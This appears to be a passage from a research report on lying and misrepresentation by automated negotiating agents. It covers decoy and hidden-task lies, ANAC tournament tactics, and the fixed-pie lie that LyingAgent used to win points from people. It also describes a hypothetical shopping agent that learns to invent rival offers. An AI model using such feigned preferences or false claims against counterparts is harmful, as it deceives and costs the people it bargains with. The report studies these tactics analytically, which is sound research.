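A negotiation domain is concave if an extra set of tasks Z never adds more work to a large set than to a smaller set contained in it: if X is part of Y, then c(Y ∪ Z) − c(Y) ≤ c(X ∪ Z) − c(X). This holds for two programs that query the same database, because they can share partial results. It also holds for postmen whose streets form a tree, with no loops. The decoy example is not concave, because the invented letter adds nothing to A's round but adds 2 to the joint round.

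A task-oriented domain is modular if combining two lists of tasks saves only the cost of the tasks they share: c(X ∪ Y) = c(X) + c(Y) − c(X ∩ Y), where c is the cost of completing a list. In Zlotkin and Rosenschein's example, two agents send faxes and pay once for each connection, however many pages they send.

The 1996 article covers all 27 combinations of domain, deal and lie. The table shows which lies can benefit the liar, according to the article's theorems. An entry means that the lie benefits the liar in at least one situation of that type, but not necessarily in all of them.

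| Costs | Pure deals | Mixed deals | All-or-nothing deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subadditive | Hidden, phantom, decoy | Hidden, decoy; phantom if unpunished | Decoy; phantom if unpunished |
| Concave | Hidden, phantom, decoy | Hidden | None |
| Modular | Hidden | Hidden | None |

Pure deals do badly at deterring lies because a handful of letters can be divided in only a few ways, so a small lie can rule out every division except the one the liar wants. With a lottery, the odds can shift gradually, so a false announcement no longer produces a sudden jump in the liar's favor.

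In concave domains, an agent cannot gain by inventing a decoy task. The decoy adds at least as much to the work the liar claims it would do alone as it adds to the joint job. The gain the agents appear to share therefore stays the same or grows, and the honest agent receives half of it. The decoy saves nobody any work, so the real total gain cannot grow, and the liar is left with no more than it would get by telling the truth.

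The 1989 paper considered hidden and phantom letters, and proved that no safe lie benefits an agent if the agents always end up with an all-or-nothing deal. It conjectured that the same was true of mixed deals in general. *The case of the lying postman* (1993) reported that the conjecture was false, because an agent can benefit from hiding letters under mixed deals.

In an example from the 1996 article, whether a postman benefits from hiding a letter depends on which deals the rules allow. Six houses surround the post office, and the round trip to each is 2 units. Each postman has letters for five houses, four of which are the same, so honest postmen save 4 units of travel each by sharing the work. Suppose one postman hides a letter for a house that the other must also visit. The two may then agree to split the houses into a group of two and a group of four, with a three-in-four chance that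 the hider takes the smaller group. That group includes the house with the hidden letter, so the hider usually delivers it without an extra trip and saves 4.5 units on average. If the rules had allowed only all-or-nothing deals, the hider would have saved 3.83 on average, less than by being honest.

### A gap in the guarantee against hiding

The right-hand column of the table overstates the protection against hidden tasks. Suppose agent A has faxes for six cities and B has faxes for two of the same six, at a cost of 1 per connection. This is a modular domain, so under all-or-nothing deals no lie should benefit the liar. If both are honest, A sends everything with probability 5/6. Its expected cost is 5, compared with 6 if it worked alone, so it gains 1. If A hides its fax to one of the shared cities, its announced cost falls to 5, while the joint job still costs 6. A then does the joint job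 with probability only 3/4. When B does it instead, A must send the hidden fax itself, at a cost of 1. A's expected cost is now 4.75, so its gain rises to 1.25, while B's falls from 1 to 0.5.

The lie works because A has the longer list, so A is likely to do the whole job and send the hidden fax along with B's fax to the same city. In the ring example, A more often stayed at home and had to make a separate trip. Zlotkin and Rosenschein's proof for hidden tasks holds if the hider's true costs are no higher than the other agent's, but one step fails without that condition.

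The design still improves on pure deals, under which even an agent with an equally long round can profit from hiding a letter. Like the decoy theorem, the gap affects the agent with more work to do. Companies adopting these rules would have to monitor that agent or find an independent way to check its list.

### When goals themselves are private

Postmen never deliver each other's letters by accident, but in many other situations one agent's actions can help or hinder another's. Zlotkin and Rosenschein call these state-oriented domains, where each agent wants the world to end up in one of a certain set of states and actions have side effects. If a couple share a car, one of them can strand the other by driving off in it, or help the other by clearing the garage.

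Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1991), in *Incomplete Information and Deception in Multi-Agent Negotiation*, showed that agents can gain by lying in a version of the blocks world, a standard test problem in which agents pick up blocks and stack them. Their later article, *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, gives a numerical example. Picking up a block takes 1 unit of work, and so does putting it down. Agent A wants a black block on a gray one in a certain place, agent B wants a white block on a gray one somewhere else, and either goal alone takes 8 units. Together they can achieve both goals in 8 units, with one agent doing 2 and the other 6. Honest agents toss a coin for the roles, and each expects to save 4 units.

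A instead claims that it would be happy with the black block on top of any other block, which it could arrange alone with 2 units of work. It can now refuse to do more than that, so B does the other 6 units. Only one arrangement satisfies both B's goal and A's pretended one, so B builds what A secretly wanted. A gains 6 and B gains 2. A postman who hides a letter risks having to deliver it, but here B completes the hidden part of A's goal.

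Even direct opponents can lie profitably. In another example, each agent wants to reverse one stack of blocks and leave the other stack alone, so they cannot both succeed. If both are honest, they agree to draw lots and then work together on the winner's goal, and each expects to gain 2. Suppose one instead pretends that it would also accept a different arrangement, which it could reach alone with 6 units of work instead of 8. This makes its apparent stake in winning smaller, so the Nash rule raises its chance of winning from 1/2 to 4/7. If it wins, carrying out its real goal is still the least work for both agents. It now expects to gain 2.57, and its partner 1.43. Zlotkin and Rosenschein found no incentive compatible rules for state-oriented domains in which goals are private.

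### Strict and tolerant rules

Sometimes agents know each other's goals but not how much those goals are worth to each other. Two drivers who meet at a narrow bridge can see that both want to cross, but neither knows how long the other will wait. The worth of a goal is the most an agent would give up to achieve it, like a buyer's reservation price. An agent that understates this worth will have to do less of the work, unless it understates it so much that it loses the deal.

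Zlotkin and Rosenschein propose two sets of rules. In both, the agents simultaneously declare what their goals are worth, and everyone knows what each goal would cost its owner to achieve alone. If both declare at least that cost, they agree on a joint plan and split the apparent gain equally. If only one does, that agent may make the other a final offer or achieve its own goal alone. The two sets differ when both agents declare less than their costs. The strict rules then end the talks, while the tolerant rules let them continue.

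Suppose two agents each have a goal that costs 8 to achieve alone, and both goals can be achieved together for a total of 8, again split into roles of 2 and 6. Each goal is really worth 10 to its owner. Under either set of rules, both agents declare a worth of 8, the lowest figure that keeps them in the talks, and each has an expected cost of 4. Both have understated what their goals are worth, but they reach an efficient deal and neither can do better by changing its declaration.

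If each goal is worth only 6, neither agent would act alone, but together they could spend 8 to achieve goals worth 12. Under the strict rules, both declare 6 and the talks end, which wastes a possible gain of 4. Under the tolerant rules, they go ahead and each gains 2. But an agent who expected the other to declare 6 could declare 2. The two declarations would then just cover the cost, the liar would spend 2 and gain 4, and the honest agent would gain nothing. If both tried this, there would be no deal.

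Across the nine types of encounter in the article, the recommended strategies are stable in eight and efficient in six under the strict rules, and stable in seven and efficient in seven under the tolerant rules. The whole difference comes from the case just described. An earlier passage in the article describes the rules for private worth as incentive compatible, but its summary states that they are not, because agents declare only as much worth as they need to. The rules limit how far agents can benefit from understating their worth, but some understatement remains.

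### More than two agents

In *Lies in Multiagent Subadditive Task Oriented Domains*, Yagodnick and Rosenschein extend the postmen example to groups of any size, with automatically formed internet buying groups in mind. An all-or-nothing deal becomes a lottery that picks one member to do all the tasks. They arrive at the same table of lies as before, and their proof about hidden tasks has the same gap, because it works only if the hider's costs are no higher than the average of the others' costs.

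In larger groups, some members may also gain by leaving, even if everyone tells the truth. Suppose two postmen must each walk 8 units to deliver letters to the same two houses, and a third must walk 6 units to deliver a letter to a house in another direction. Together they would walk 14 units instead of 22. The rules split this saving of 8 equally, so each postman gets 2.67 and the first two get 5.33 between them. Those two would do better to leave, because they could save the full 8 without the third. Yagodnick and Rosenschein assume that the full group forms anyway.

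### What the rules take for granted

Designers must know which class a domain belongs to in order to choose the right rules, and a small change can move it to another class. If postmen may go home straight from their last delivery, costs are no longer even subadditive. Suppose two houses are each one unit from the post office, in opposite directions. Two postmen serving one house each would travel 1 unit apiece, but one postman serving both would travel 3. Real street maps have loops, so delivery domains on them are not generally concave, and a postman can gain by declaring decoy deliveries.

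All-or-nothing deals are as good as any other mixed deal in expected walking distance, but Zlotkin and Rosenschein note that two postmen who divide the letters may finish sooner. A risk-averse agent would also object to a lottery for the entire load.

Someone must also enforce the result. An agent who loses the lottery may have to do far more work than if it had never negotiated, and would rather walk away. Zlotkin and Rosenschein assume that contracts bind even then, and leave agreements that enforce themselves to future research. (Penalties for broken agreements come up again in "Promises and betrayal in Diplomacy".)

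Where the proofs hold, they show that an agent maximizing its expected gain can't do better than to be honest with an honest partner. They don't cover agents that behave differently, such as a program trained to imitate human hagglers. The rules should help more with an agent that learns from its own gains, since lying to an honest partner would earn it no extra reward.

The most restrictive assumption is that a postman can only announce a list of letters and make offers. Both sides already know every distance on the map. Agents that converse freely can also lie about the map, for example by falsely claiming that a bridge is closed. This lie doesn't involve a hidden, phantom or decoy letter, so the theorems don't protect against it.

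## Tournaments between hand-written agents

Zlotkin and Rosenschein looked for rules under which a program would have no reason to lie. In the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), by contrast, the organizers fix the rules and programmers compete to write the agent that does best under them. The competition began in 2010 with seven participants. Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues (2026), in *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results*, count more than 850 participants over 16 editions. The organizers publish the agents' code and many programmers explain their designs, so there is a good record of what people build into a negotiator to help it win.

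### The contest

In the main league, two agents (three in some years) bargain over several issues at once. In a 2025 scenario, for example, a job hunter negotiates a salary and a number of office days. Every combination of values is a possible outcome, and the scenarios in the 2017 final round had between 80 and 40,320 possible outcomes. Each agent has a utility function that scores every outcome, normally between 0 and 1. The score is usually a weighted sum of the outcome's ratings on each issue. If the job hunter gives salary a weight of 0.7 and office days a weight of 0.3, an offer that rates 0.5 on salary and 1 on office days scores 0.65. Agents cannot see each other's utility functions.

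The agents follow the alternating offers protocol and must agree before a deadline, which was three minutes in 2017. If they fail to agree, each receives its reservation value, the equivalent of a reservation price in a negotiation over several issues. An agent's score is its own average utility across many opponents and scenarios. In some years another prize has gone to the agent with the highest product of all sides' utilities. The agents can't send messages, and the main score doesn't depend on how they reached their deals.

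The agents can learn from far more offers than human negotiators can. Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues (2015) note in their survey *Learning about the opponent in automated bilateral negotiation* that two programs can exchange thousands of offers in less than a minute, while two people may exchange only ten.

### Bidding, accepting and modelling the opponent

An entry typically combines a bidding strategy, a rule for accepting offers and an opponent model. *ChargingBoul* (Shymanski, 2025) describes all three for an agent that missed first place in 2022 by 0.001.

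ChargingBoul's bidding strategy sets a target for its own utility and lowers it over time. If t is the share of the time that has passed, the target is

g(t) = m + (1 − m)(1 − t^(1/E)),

where m is the lowest target the agent will reach and E controls how early it gives way. With the usual settings, m = 0.5 and E = 0.1, the target is still 0.9995 halfway through. It falls to 0.83 when a tenth of the time remains and to 0.5 at the deadline. Negotiation researchers call this kind of late concession a Boulware strategy. At each turn the agent picks a random offer worth about as much to it as the target.

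ChargingBoul accepts the opponent's offer if it is worth more than the offer ChargingBoul would make next.

ChargingBoul's opponent model estimates what the other side wants and how it concedes. For the second estimate, the agent splits the opponent's past offers into an earlier and a later half. If the later half contains more distinct offers, the agent splits that half again, and so on. An opponent that passes this test five times is still trying out new offers in the last 3% of the negotiation, so ChargingBoul classes it as Boulware and concedes equally late next time. It classes the rest as conceders or as hardliners, which barely move. Near the deadline, it makes extra concessions to Boulware opponents but not to hardliners, on the reasoning that in a tournament a failed deal hurts a hardliner more.

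### How an offer can mislead a model

ChargingBoul estimates its opponent's preferences with a frequency model, which counts how often each value appears in the opponent's offers and treats the most common values as preferred. Such a model must also estimate how much each issue matters to the opponent. *Deep Learnable Strategy Templates for Multi-Issue Bilateral Negotiation*, a 2022 paper on agents that learn their tactics, does this by comparing separate stretches of the bidding history. Many models treat an issue as important if the opponent rarely changes its demand on it.

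The two flatmates show how this can go wrong. Ann values the desk at 7 points, the lamp at 3 and the bicycle at 0. Suppose Ben's agent counts how often Ann's agent asks for each item across ten offers.

| What Ann's agent does | Desk | Lamp | Bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for everything twice, for the desk and lamp five times, then for the desk alone | 10 | 7 | 2 |
| Asks for everything nine times, then for the desk and lamp | 10 | 10 | 9 |
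| Asks for everything twice, then for the desk and bicycle eight times | 10 | 2 | 10 |

In the first row, the counts reproduce Ann's true ranking. In the second, she concedes so late that the counts reveal almost nothing. In the third, the bicycle seems to matter to her as much as the desk. If Ann's agent now offers to swap the bicycle for the lamp, Ben's agent will treat the offer as a real concession, even though Ann gains 3 points from the swap.

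Slow concession can also produce a false belief if the model assumes the opponent will concede sooner. *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (2026) describes a model that compares possible sets of preferences for the opponent and gives more weight to those under which each offer is worth roughly what a gradually conceding opponent would demand by then. Suppose Ben's agent considers only two possibilities for Ann, her true values or a false set of 4 for the desk, 3 for the lamp and 3 for the bicycle. Halfway through, the model predicts that she will demand about 7 points, but she is still asking for the desk and the lamp. These are worth 10 points under her true values and 7 under the false set, so the model shifts towards the false set. Ben's agent infers that Ann has given up a bicycle she wanted, when she has never asked for it and has conceded nothing.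 The paper allows the assumption of gradual concession to be replaced, and a model that allowed for stubborn opponents would make this mistake less often.

The third row of the table is misrepresentation under this report's definition. Slow concession is harder to classify, because Ann's agent may simply be holding out for a good deal, and the error comes from an assumption by Ben's programmer.

A misleading offer is riskier than cheap talk because the other side can accept it. If Ben's agent had agreed to let Ann have the desk and the bicycle, she would have ended with 7 points instead of 10. Misleading offers are therefore safest when many outcomes are worth nearly the same to the agent and it can choose the ones that give the wrong impression. A scenario with 40,320 outcomes has far more such outcomes than one with three household items.

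### What strong entries did

Several programmers of successful agents tried to hide their agents' strategies. The 2017 winner, Takaki Matsune's PonPokoAgent, averaged a utility of 0.75 in a final of eight agents. Aydoğan, Fujita and colleagues (2021) report in *ANAC 2017* that it chose one of five bidding patterns at random before each negotiation, because opponents met it five times in each scenario and might otherwise learn to predict it. In one pattern, it never made an offer worth less than 0.78 to itself. In another, its offers stayed above 0.9 until the last 1% of the time, when the minimum dropped to about 0.7. Rubick, which came third, also randomized how fast it conceded. Shymanski says ChargingBoul makes random offers to explore the possible deals and to make its strategy "harder to detect".

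This is concealment, and most of it is only withholding information. Choosing randomly among equally good offers makes an opponent's model less accurate without leading the opponent to any particular false belief.

Two other entries tried harder to create an impression. ParsCat2, which won the 2017 prize for the product of utilities, alternates between better and worse offers because, according to its developers, this may make it appear flexible. In *ANAC 2022*, Avi Amsalem (2022) describes an agent that starts by making only demanding offers, so that opponents that learn from past negotiations will expect it to stay tough. It softens if three negotiations in a row end without a deal. Amsalem compares the idea to discovering that the FBI has bugged your car and feeding the listeners false information. The strategy comes close to a bluff about the agent's intentions, but it doesn't involve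 false information about its preferences.

Other strong agents did well without such tricks. In 2019 the organizers gave agents only a partial ranking of their own preferences. *Challenges and Main Results of the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2019* (Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues, 2020) attributes success that year to accurate estimates of both sides' utilities. The winner, AgentGG, used frequency statistics and had an average score of 0.76.

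The agent MiCRO came second out of 15 in 2023 without any opponent model. It proposes outcomes in order from best to worst for itself, moving to the next one each time the opponent makes a new offer. The order in which its offers first appear reveals how it ranks them, so MiCRO did well while hiding almost nothing except how far it would concede. *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* reports its designers' conclusion that the usual ANAC scenarios may be too simple to reward sophisticated modelling. If so, these scenarios may also understate what an agent could gain by misleading an opponent's model.

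Misleading offers are even less useful in a separate league, in which agents run factories and trade with suppliers and customers. Aydoğan and colleagues report that in 2025, for the second year running, its winners relied on rules of thumb about the market instead of complex opponent models. An agent that draws no conclusions from a misleading offer can't be deceived by it. One of three joint winners in the simpler track aimed to share the gains proportionally and agree quickly.

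### Selection among programmers

A person wrote each of these tactics, so none of them was emergent in the sense used here. Tournaments show which of the programmers' tactics a scoring rule favors. When agents were scored on their own utility, conceding late and bidding unpredictably worked well, but there is little sign that they needed to display false preferences to win.

Selection also carries over from year to year because entrants can study earlier code. CaduceusDC16, the runner-up in 2017, polled agents that had succeeded in previous years. It accepted an offer if at least half of them voted to, and otherwise built a counteroffer from their most popular choices on each issue. It could therefore repeat another programmer's bluff even if its own developers hadn't planned one.

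The programmers' accounts are weaker evidence of their motives than of their methods. The accounts are short, and a programmer who delayed concessions to get better deals may not have cared whether the delay also confused an opponent's model.

By 2025 some entries were no longer written entirely by hand. SAC Agent, a joint winner of the main league that year, used reinforcement learning to decide how quickly to lower its demands. Such an agent could learn to hold out longer if it is rewarded for good deals, but it has little room to discover something like Ann's feint as long as a person designs the rest of its strategy.

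### The 2026 league: misleading as the task

In 2019, ANAC ran a league for the party game Werewolf, in which agents had to work out who was deceiving them. The 2026 Automated Negotiation League made misleading the opponent part of the task in an ordinary negotiation. Two agents exchanged offers for a fixed number of rounds, which both knew in advance. They met repeatedly but could not store anything between negotiations, so Amsalem's plan of building a reputation would not have worked.

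The first part of the score is the agent's advantage. This is its utility from the deal minus its reservation value, divided by the most it could have gained:

advantage of A = (u_A(deal) − r_A) / (max u_A − r_A).

If A's best outcome is worth 1 and its reservation value is 0.3, a deal worth 0.8 gives it an advantage of (0.8 − 0.3)/(1 − 0.3), or about 0.71. Without a deal, its advantage is 0.

The second part is a share of one extra point. Each agent's opponent model must estimate the other's utility function, and the organizers compare the estimate with the truth using Kendall's tau. This statistic looks at every pair of outcomes and checks whether the estimate puts them in the right order. It equals the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so it runs from 1 for a perfect ranking to −1 for a completely reversed one. (The league uses a version called tau-b,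 which also adjusts for ties.) The organizers add 1 and divide by 2, which gives an accuracy between 0 and 1. Agent A's share of the extra point is then

accuracy of A / (accuracy of A + accuracy of B).

Suppose A's estimate of B's preferences has a correlation of 0.6 with the truth, and B's estimate of A's has a correlation of −0.2. Their accuracies are 0.8 and 0.4, so A receives 0.8/1.2, or two thirds of the point, and B receives one third. A also scores 0.71 from the deal above, for a total of 0.71 + 0.67 = 1.38.

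The league's overview describes the extra point as a reward for misleading the opponent, but the formula also rewards judging them accurately. The following cases show how the two combine.

| Accuracy of A's model | Accuracy of B's model | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
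| No model | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |

Random guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5 on average, and an agent that merely hides its preferences can lower its opponent's accuracy to about that level. To lower it further, the agent must make its opponent rank many pairs of outcomes in the wrong order. The formula therefore rewards misrepresentation more than concealment, which the ordinary score did not do directly. In the fourth row, however, A gains more than half of the point even though it barely misled B. The last row follows from a special rule that an agent without a working opponent model gets no share, even if it deceives its opponent.

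The extra point also has a fixed size, so one agent's gain from it is the other's loss. If the agents deceive each other equally well, they split it evenly, as two transparent agents would.

Misleading an opponent helps an agent only if it gains more than it gives up in the deal. If A's accuracy is 0.8, lowering B's from 0.5 to 0.4 earns A an extra 0.05 points, so A should accept a worse deal for this only if the deal reduces its advantage by less than 0.05. MiCRO's orderly list of offers would instead help any opponent that looked for the pattern.

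### The closing leaderboard

ANAC held trial tournaments throughout the 2026 season. In an early one in March, with only 448 negotiations, three simple baseline agents scored higher the more slowly they conceded. The Boulware agent, which conceded the slowest, scored 4,686, one that conceded steadily scored 4,511, and one that conceded quickly scored 4,173, according to ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL)* (2026).

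The organizers announced the winners in Bremen on 20 August 2026. The closing leaderboard comes from the last trial tournament, not the final. In that trial, 40 entrants held 25,600 negotiations across eight scenarios. ANAC's *Tournament 19190 Results* lists ChangAgent first with a score of 5,154, followed by AgentNexus_2.0 with 5,092 and Snake with 5,020. The organizers' default agent came last with 1,245. The same top three had also led the four preceding trials, though AgentNexus_2.0 won two of them.

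The final ranking may differ from this table. ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League* (2026) lists 32 entries cleared for the official competition, and Snake and two others in the top ten were not among them. Rankings can also change a lot between rounds. In the previous year's league, UfunATAgent placed eleventh of the twelve finalists on qualification scores and then came third in the final, according to ANAC's *ANL 2025* (2025).

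The leaderboard shows only total scores, so a high score could come from good deals, accurate modelling or successful deception. Some clues suggest that deals mattered a lot. No entrant scored above 10,000 in any negotiation, and the formula allows at most two points, so one point probably corresponds to 5,000 on the leaderboard. A failed negotiation with an evenly split extra point would then score 2,500. OverlapConceder, in 26th place, did almost as well as ChangAgent in its better negotiations, with a quarter of its scores above 6,893, compared with 6,924 for ChangAgent. But its median was only 2,591, compared with ChangAgent's 5,478. The most likely explanation is that OverlapConceder failed to reach a worthwhile deal much more often.

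Four entrants also had at least one negotiation with a negative score. Since a share of the extra point can't be negative, each must have made a deal worth less to it than walking away. A programming error could cause this, but so could a misleading offer that the opponent accepted.

The organizers planned to add the entrants' code to a public package. Researchers could use it to run the same agents with and without the extra point, and count how often false preferences improved the deal itself. That would separate deception that the 2026 league rewarded from deception that is useful in bargaining anyway.

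## Agents that bargain with people

People make far fewer offers than the programs in ANAC's agent-only leagues, often tell each other what they want, and care whether a deal is fair. Gratch, Nazari and Johnson (2016), in *The Misrepresentation Game*, worked out how a purely selfish negotiator could exploit these tendencies and tested the method on people.

### A greedy offer that looks fair

Suppose a man and a woman are dividing three apples and three oranges. Each piece of fruit is worth $5 to him, while she values an apple at $10 and an orange at nothing. If both are honest, she can take two apples and leave him the rest, which gives each of them fruit worth $20 to them. But if she claims to like all the fruit equally, three pieces each looks like an even split. She offers him the oranges and keeps the apples. He gets $15, half of what the whole basket is worth to him, and she gets $30.

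Gratch and colleagues call this the fixed-pie lie. The liar pretends to have the same preferences as the other side, so there seems to be nothing to gain from trading. It is a form of feigned interest, because the woman appears to give up oranges that she wanted. People readily believe the lie because negotiators often assume from the start that the other side wants what they want. The liar also makes the offer, and so avoids the unlucky tie-break that Anna risked when she copied Bart's preferences exactly.

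The lying agent must first find out what the other side wants. It asks questions such as "Do you like apples better than oranges?" and then claims to agree with the answers. Gratch and colleagues simulated this in negotiations over five issues, against an honest partner with the opposite preferences. Lying helped the agent most once it had asked enough questions to learn the partner's full ranking. It also helped after only a few questions, but honesty did better at some points in between. An agent that lies too early may claim to like apples best and then learn that the partner likes them least. It must then either take the apples or admit the lie.

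For the test on people, the researchers recruited 75 participants online and asked them to imagine negotiating in writing over a basket of fruit. Every participant received the same offer, but the opponent's statements about its own preferences varied. Participants rated the offer and the opponent on five-point scales.

| Opponent's statements | Accepted the offer | Fairness of offer | Satisfaction | Trust in opponent |
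|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsely claimed the participant's preferences | 88% | 3.73 | 3.73 | 3.15 |
| Gave its true preferences | 58% | 2.81 | 3.12 | 3.04 |
| Gave no preferences | 56% | 3.04 | 3.26 | 3.19 |

The liar's advantages in acceptance and fairness were statistically significant, but the differences in trust were not. However, the honest opponent was also greedy. It revealed that both sides could gain from a trade and then kept most of the gain. So the lie made a greedy offer more acceptable, but an honest opponent with a more generous offer might have done better than 58%. The participants also had nothing at stake.

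Nazari, Lucas and Gratch (2017), in *Fixed-pie Lie in Action*, tested the fixed-pie lie in live bargaining between an agent and people. The lying agent won more points, and people still saw it as fair and honest. In a second study, they had lying agents push for more. These agents gained a lot in the short term but left people dissatisfied, which could lose them future deals.

Gratch and colleagues also suggest that the man can defend himself by proposing the reverse division, in which he takes the apples and she takes the oranges. If she really liked all the fruit equally, she wouldn't mind. In fact this deal is worth nothing to her, so a refusal would expose the lie.

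### The Human-Agent League

ANAC added a league for bargaining with people in 2017. *Results of the First Annual Human-Agent League* (Mell, Gratch and colleagues, 2018) describes how each agent faced 25 Americans, one at a time, for ten minutes each. The two sides divided four kinds of items. Both valued the same kind most but differed over two others, so a trade could help both. People could make offers, state preferences, show emotions and choose from a list of set phrases, while agents could send any message. The organizers paid every participant and gave higher scorers more tickets in a lottery for $10 prizes.

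LyingAgent, written by Zahra Nazari, used the fixed-pie lie and scored highest. It averaged 9.64 points more than Pinocchio, the organizers' baseline agent, which asked about preferences and made fair offers. LyingAgent took close to 70% of the points in its negotiations. The runner-up, Cena, beat Pinocchio by 6.86 points without this lie. It opened by demanding about 90% of the total value, conceded slowly and used aggressive language. The difference between LyingAgent and Cena was not statistically significant, so the league results don't show that lying works better than openly bargaining hard.

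Lying may have damaged goodwill less, though. After each negotiation, people rated how satisfied they were, how much they liked the agent and whether they would negotiate with it again. Pinocchio was the most liked on this seven-point measure, followed by Wotan, 1.18 points lower, and Elphaba, 1.47 points lower. Every agent except LyingAgent tended to be less liked when it took a larger share of the negotiation points. For LyingAgent the trend was slightly positive, as one would expect if people didn't notice how uneven the deals were. This evidence is weak because the trend was not significant and people's opinions of LyingAgent varied widely.

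LyingAgent depended on people being honest with it. When it made many offers, it did well if the person had told it their preferences and much worse if they hadn't. People could lie about their preferences too, but Mell and colleagues found that they rarely did.

Nazari programmed this lie, so it wasn't emergent. But the league gave separate prizes for points and for likeability, and the lie earned more points than Pinocchio's fair dealing. A program that learned from its scores against similar people could learn the same tactic.

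The organizers expected such tactics to backfire if the same two sides met again, so for the 2018 league they had each person bargain with the same agent three times, for seven minutes each. *The Likeability-Success Tradeoff* (Mell, Gratch and colleagues, 2019) reports that Equalist won among ten entries, with an average total of 89.7 points compared with 77.0 across all agents. Equalist offered the person a good deal in the first negotiation in exchange for a good deal for itself in the second, and then bargained hard in the third.

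| | First negotiation | Second negotiation | Third negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equalist | 24.5 | 36.1 | about 29 |
| Average of all agents | 24.8 | 26.7 | 25.9 |

Equalist gave up almost nothing by doing the favor, compared with what other agents earned in the first negotiation, but it gained a lot in return. Mell and colleagues suggest that people remember owing a favor but not how large it was. An agent that presents an ordinary deal as a sacrifice comes close to misrepresentation, even if it never misstates a preference.

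People generally liked an agent less the further ahead of them it finished. This didn't hold when the two sides had missed most of the available joint gains, perhaps because people were then less aware that they were losing. The fixed-pie lie also relies on people not noticing that they are losing. But none of the strategies that Mell and colleagues describe for 2018 involved such a lie, so the league didn't test whether LyingAgent could have kept its advantage over three meetings.

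### What people would let an agent do

Programmers chose the tactics in these leagues, but an agent that shops or sells for someone may take its instructions from that person. In their survey of 741 Americans, Mell and colleagues also tested whether people approve of different tactics for an agent than for themselves. They told some respondents to imagine negotiating something important, such as a house purchase, and others to imagine programming an agent to do it.

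People who would bargain through an agent approved of deception more than those who would bargain themselves (an average of 4.17 versus 3.86). The scale combines misrepresentation with withholding information and tactical displays of negative emotion, so it doesn't isolate false claims. Experienced negotiators approved of deception more than novices did when they would bargain themselves, but not clearly more when an agent would bargain for them. The difference in approval between using an agent and bargaining oneself was therefore largest among novices, who seemed more willing to let a machine deceive than to do it themselves. A smaller survey of 173 people found a difference in the same direction (4.00 versus 3.74), but it could have been due to chance.

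Earlier experiments by Celso de Melo and colleagues had found the opposite, that people who programmed an agent treated others more fairly than people who acted directly. Mell and colleagues point out that de Melo's participants had to specify a response to every possible offer, whereas their own respondents only approved general tactics. People may find it easier to excuse approving a tactic such as "exaggerate the attractiveness of your alternatives" than writing out each unfair reply.

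A third study tested whether a single negotiation could change these views. The researchers asked 190 people how they wanted their own agent to behave, had them bargain for ten minutes with what was supposedly another participant's agent, and then asked again. Half of the agent designs opened with an extreme demand and conceded slowly, while the others made fair offers. Each type had a polite version and a rude one. All of the agents answered questions about their preferences honestly.

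| Agent encountered | Agent's points | Person's points | Approval of deception before | Approval of deception after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tough | 36.6 | 24.7 | 4.10 | 4.32 |
| Fair | 32.0 | 30.0 | 4.30 | 3.99 |

An opponent's toughness affected how willing people were to deceive, but rudeness made no reliable difference. Mell and colleagues emphasize that tough opponents made people more willing to deceive, though their figures better support the finding that fair negotiations made them less willing. The fall in approval of deception after a fair negotiation was statistically significant, while the rise after a tough one was not significant by itself. The difference between the two groups' changes was clear.

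These attitudes matter because the person who sets an agent's goal can ask for misrepresentation or merely tolerate it. If they ask for it, the resulting lies are instructed rather than emergent. Tolerance is harder to detect. Suppose a shopper tells an agent only to get the lowest price, and the agent has learned to invent rival offers. The shopper may be pleased with the price and never read the messages, and a developer who judges the agent by customer satisfaction would have no complaint to act on. The lies harm the seller, who has no say in how the agent is built.

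The surveys can't show how often this would happen. They measure what people say they would authorise, and in the first two, the answers had no consequences.

### When telling the truth pays

Disclosure can help a negotiator too. *An Agent Design for Repeated Negotiation and Information Revelation with People*, by Peled, Gal and Kraus, gives the example of two airlines negotiating over seats on each other's flights. If one reveals that a flight is nearly empty, the other can move passengers onto it from overbooked flights, but may also demand a lower price.

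The same researchers had studied this choice in a simpler setting. In *A Study of Computational and Human Strategies in Revelation Games* (Peled, Gal and Kraus, 2011), two players trade colored chips that they need to cross a board. Each has a goal square that the other can't identify for certain. Before trading, each player may reveal this goal or keep it hidden. Revealing it makes a useful trade easier to find, while hiding it lets a player ask for more chips than the goal requires.

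Their agent, SIGAL, used records of human games to predict how people would respond in each case, and revealed its goal only when it expected to gain by doing so. It scored higher than both people and an agent that followed an equilibrium strategy, and it also reached agreement more often. It succeeded partly because people who had revealed their own goals tended to accept offers that favored SIGAL. Even so, according to *A study of computational and human strategies in revelation games* (2014), a later account of the work, people did better against SIGAL than against each other.

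A second agent, MERN, played a longer game in which it could reveal information gradually. Each player had 16 chips that the other couldn't see, and neither could reach the goal without trading. In each of up to five rounds, the players chose which chips to show and then made offers. MERN learned from 97 games between people to predict what they would reveal, propose and accept. It then searched ahead for the moves with the highest expected score.

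Peled and colleagues recruited 410 people: 185 played against the agent MERN, 186 against each other, and 39 against an agent designed by an expert. MERN combined generous proposals with hard bargaining. Its cooperative proposals were worth an average of 83.5 points to the other side, compared with 37.5 for cooperative proposals between people. For 78% of MERN's proposals, no alternative would have made one player better off without making the other worse off, compared with 17% of people's proposals. People accepted 19% of MERN's individual offers and 36% of offers from other people, but they often gave in when MERN persisted. People who played MERN still scored higher than those who played another person.

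So an agent trained only to raise its own score learned to disclose information, and its partners also benefited. The rules made disclosure more likely, because a player could offer only chips it had already shown. They also made lying impossible, since nobody could show a chip they didn't have. The experiments therefore compare disclosure with silence, and don't establish that MERN would have stayed truthful if it could have lied about its chips.

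People seem willing to disclose even without such a calculation. In *Reasoning about goal revelation in human negotiation*, Dsouza, Gal and colleagues found that most people agreed to reveal their goals when asked, and that doing so led to more beneficial agreements. This willingness would give LyingAgent the information it needs.

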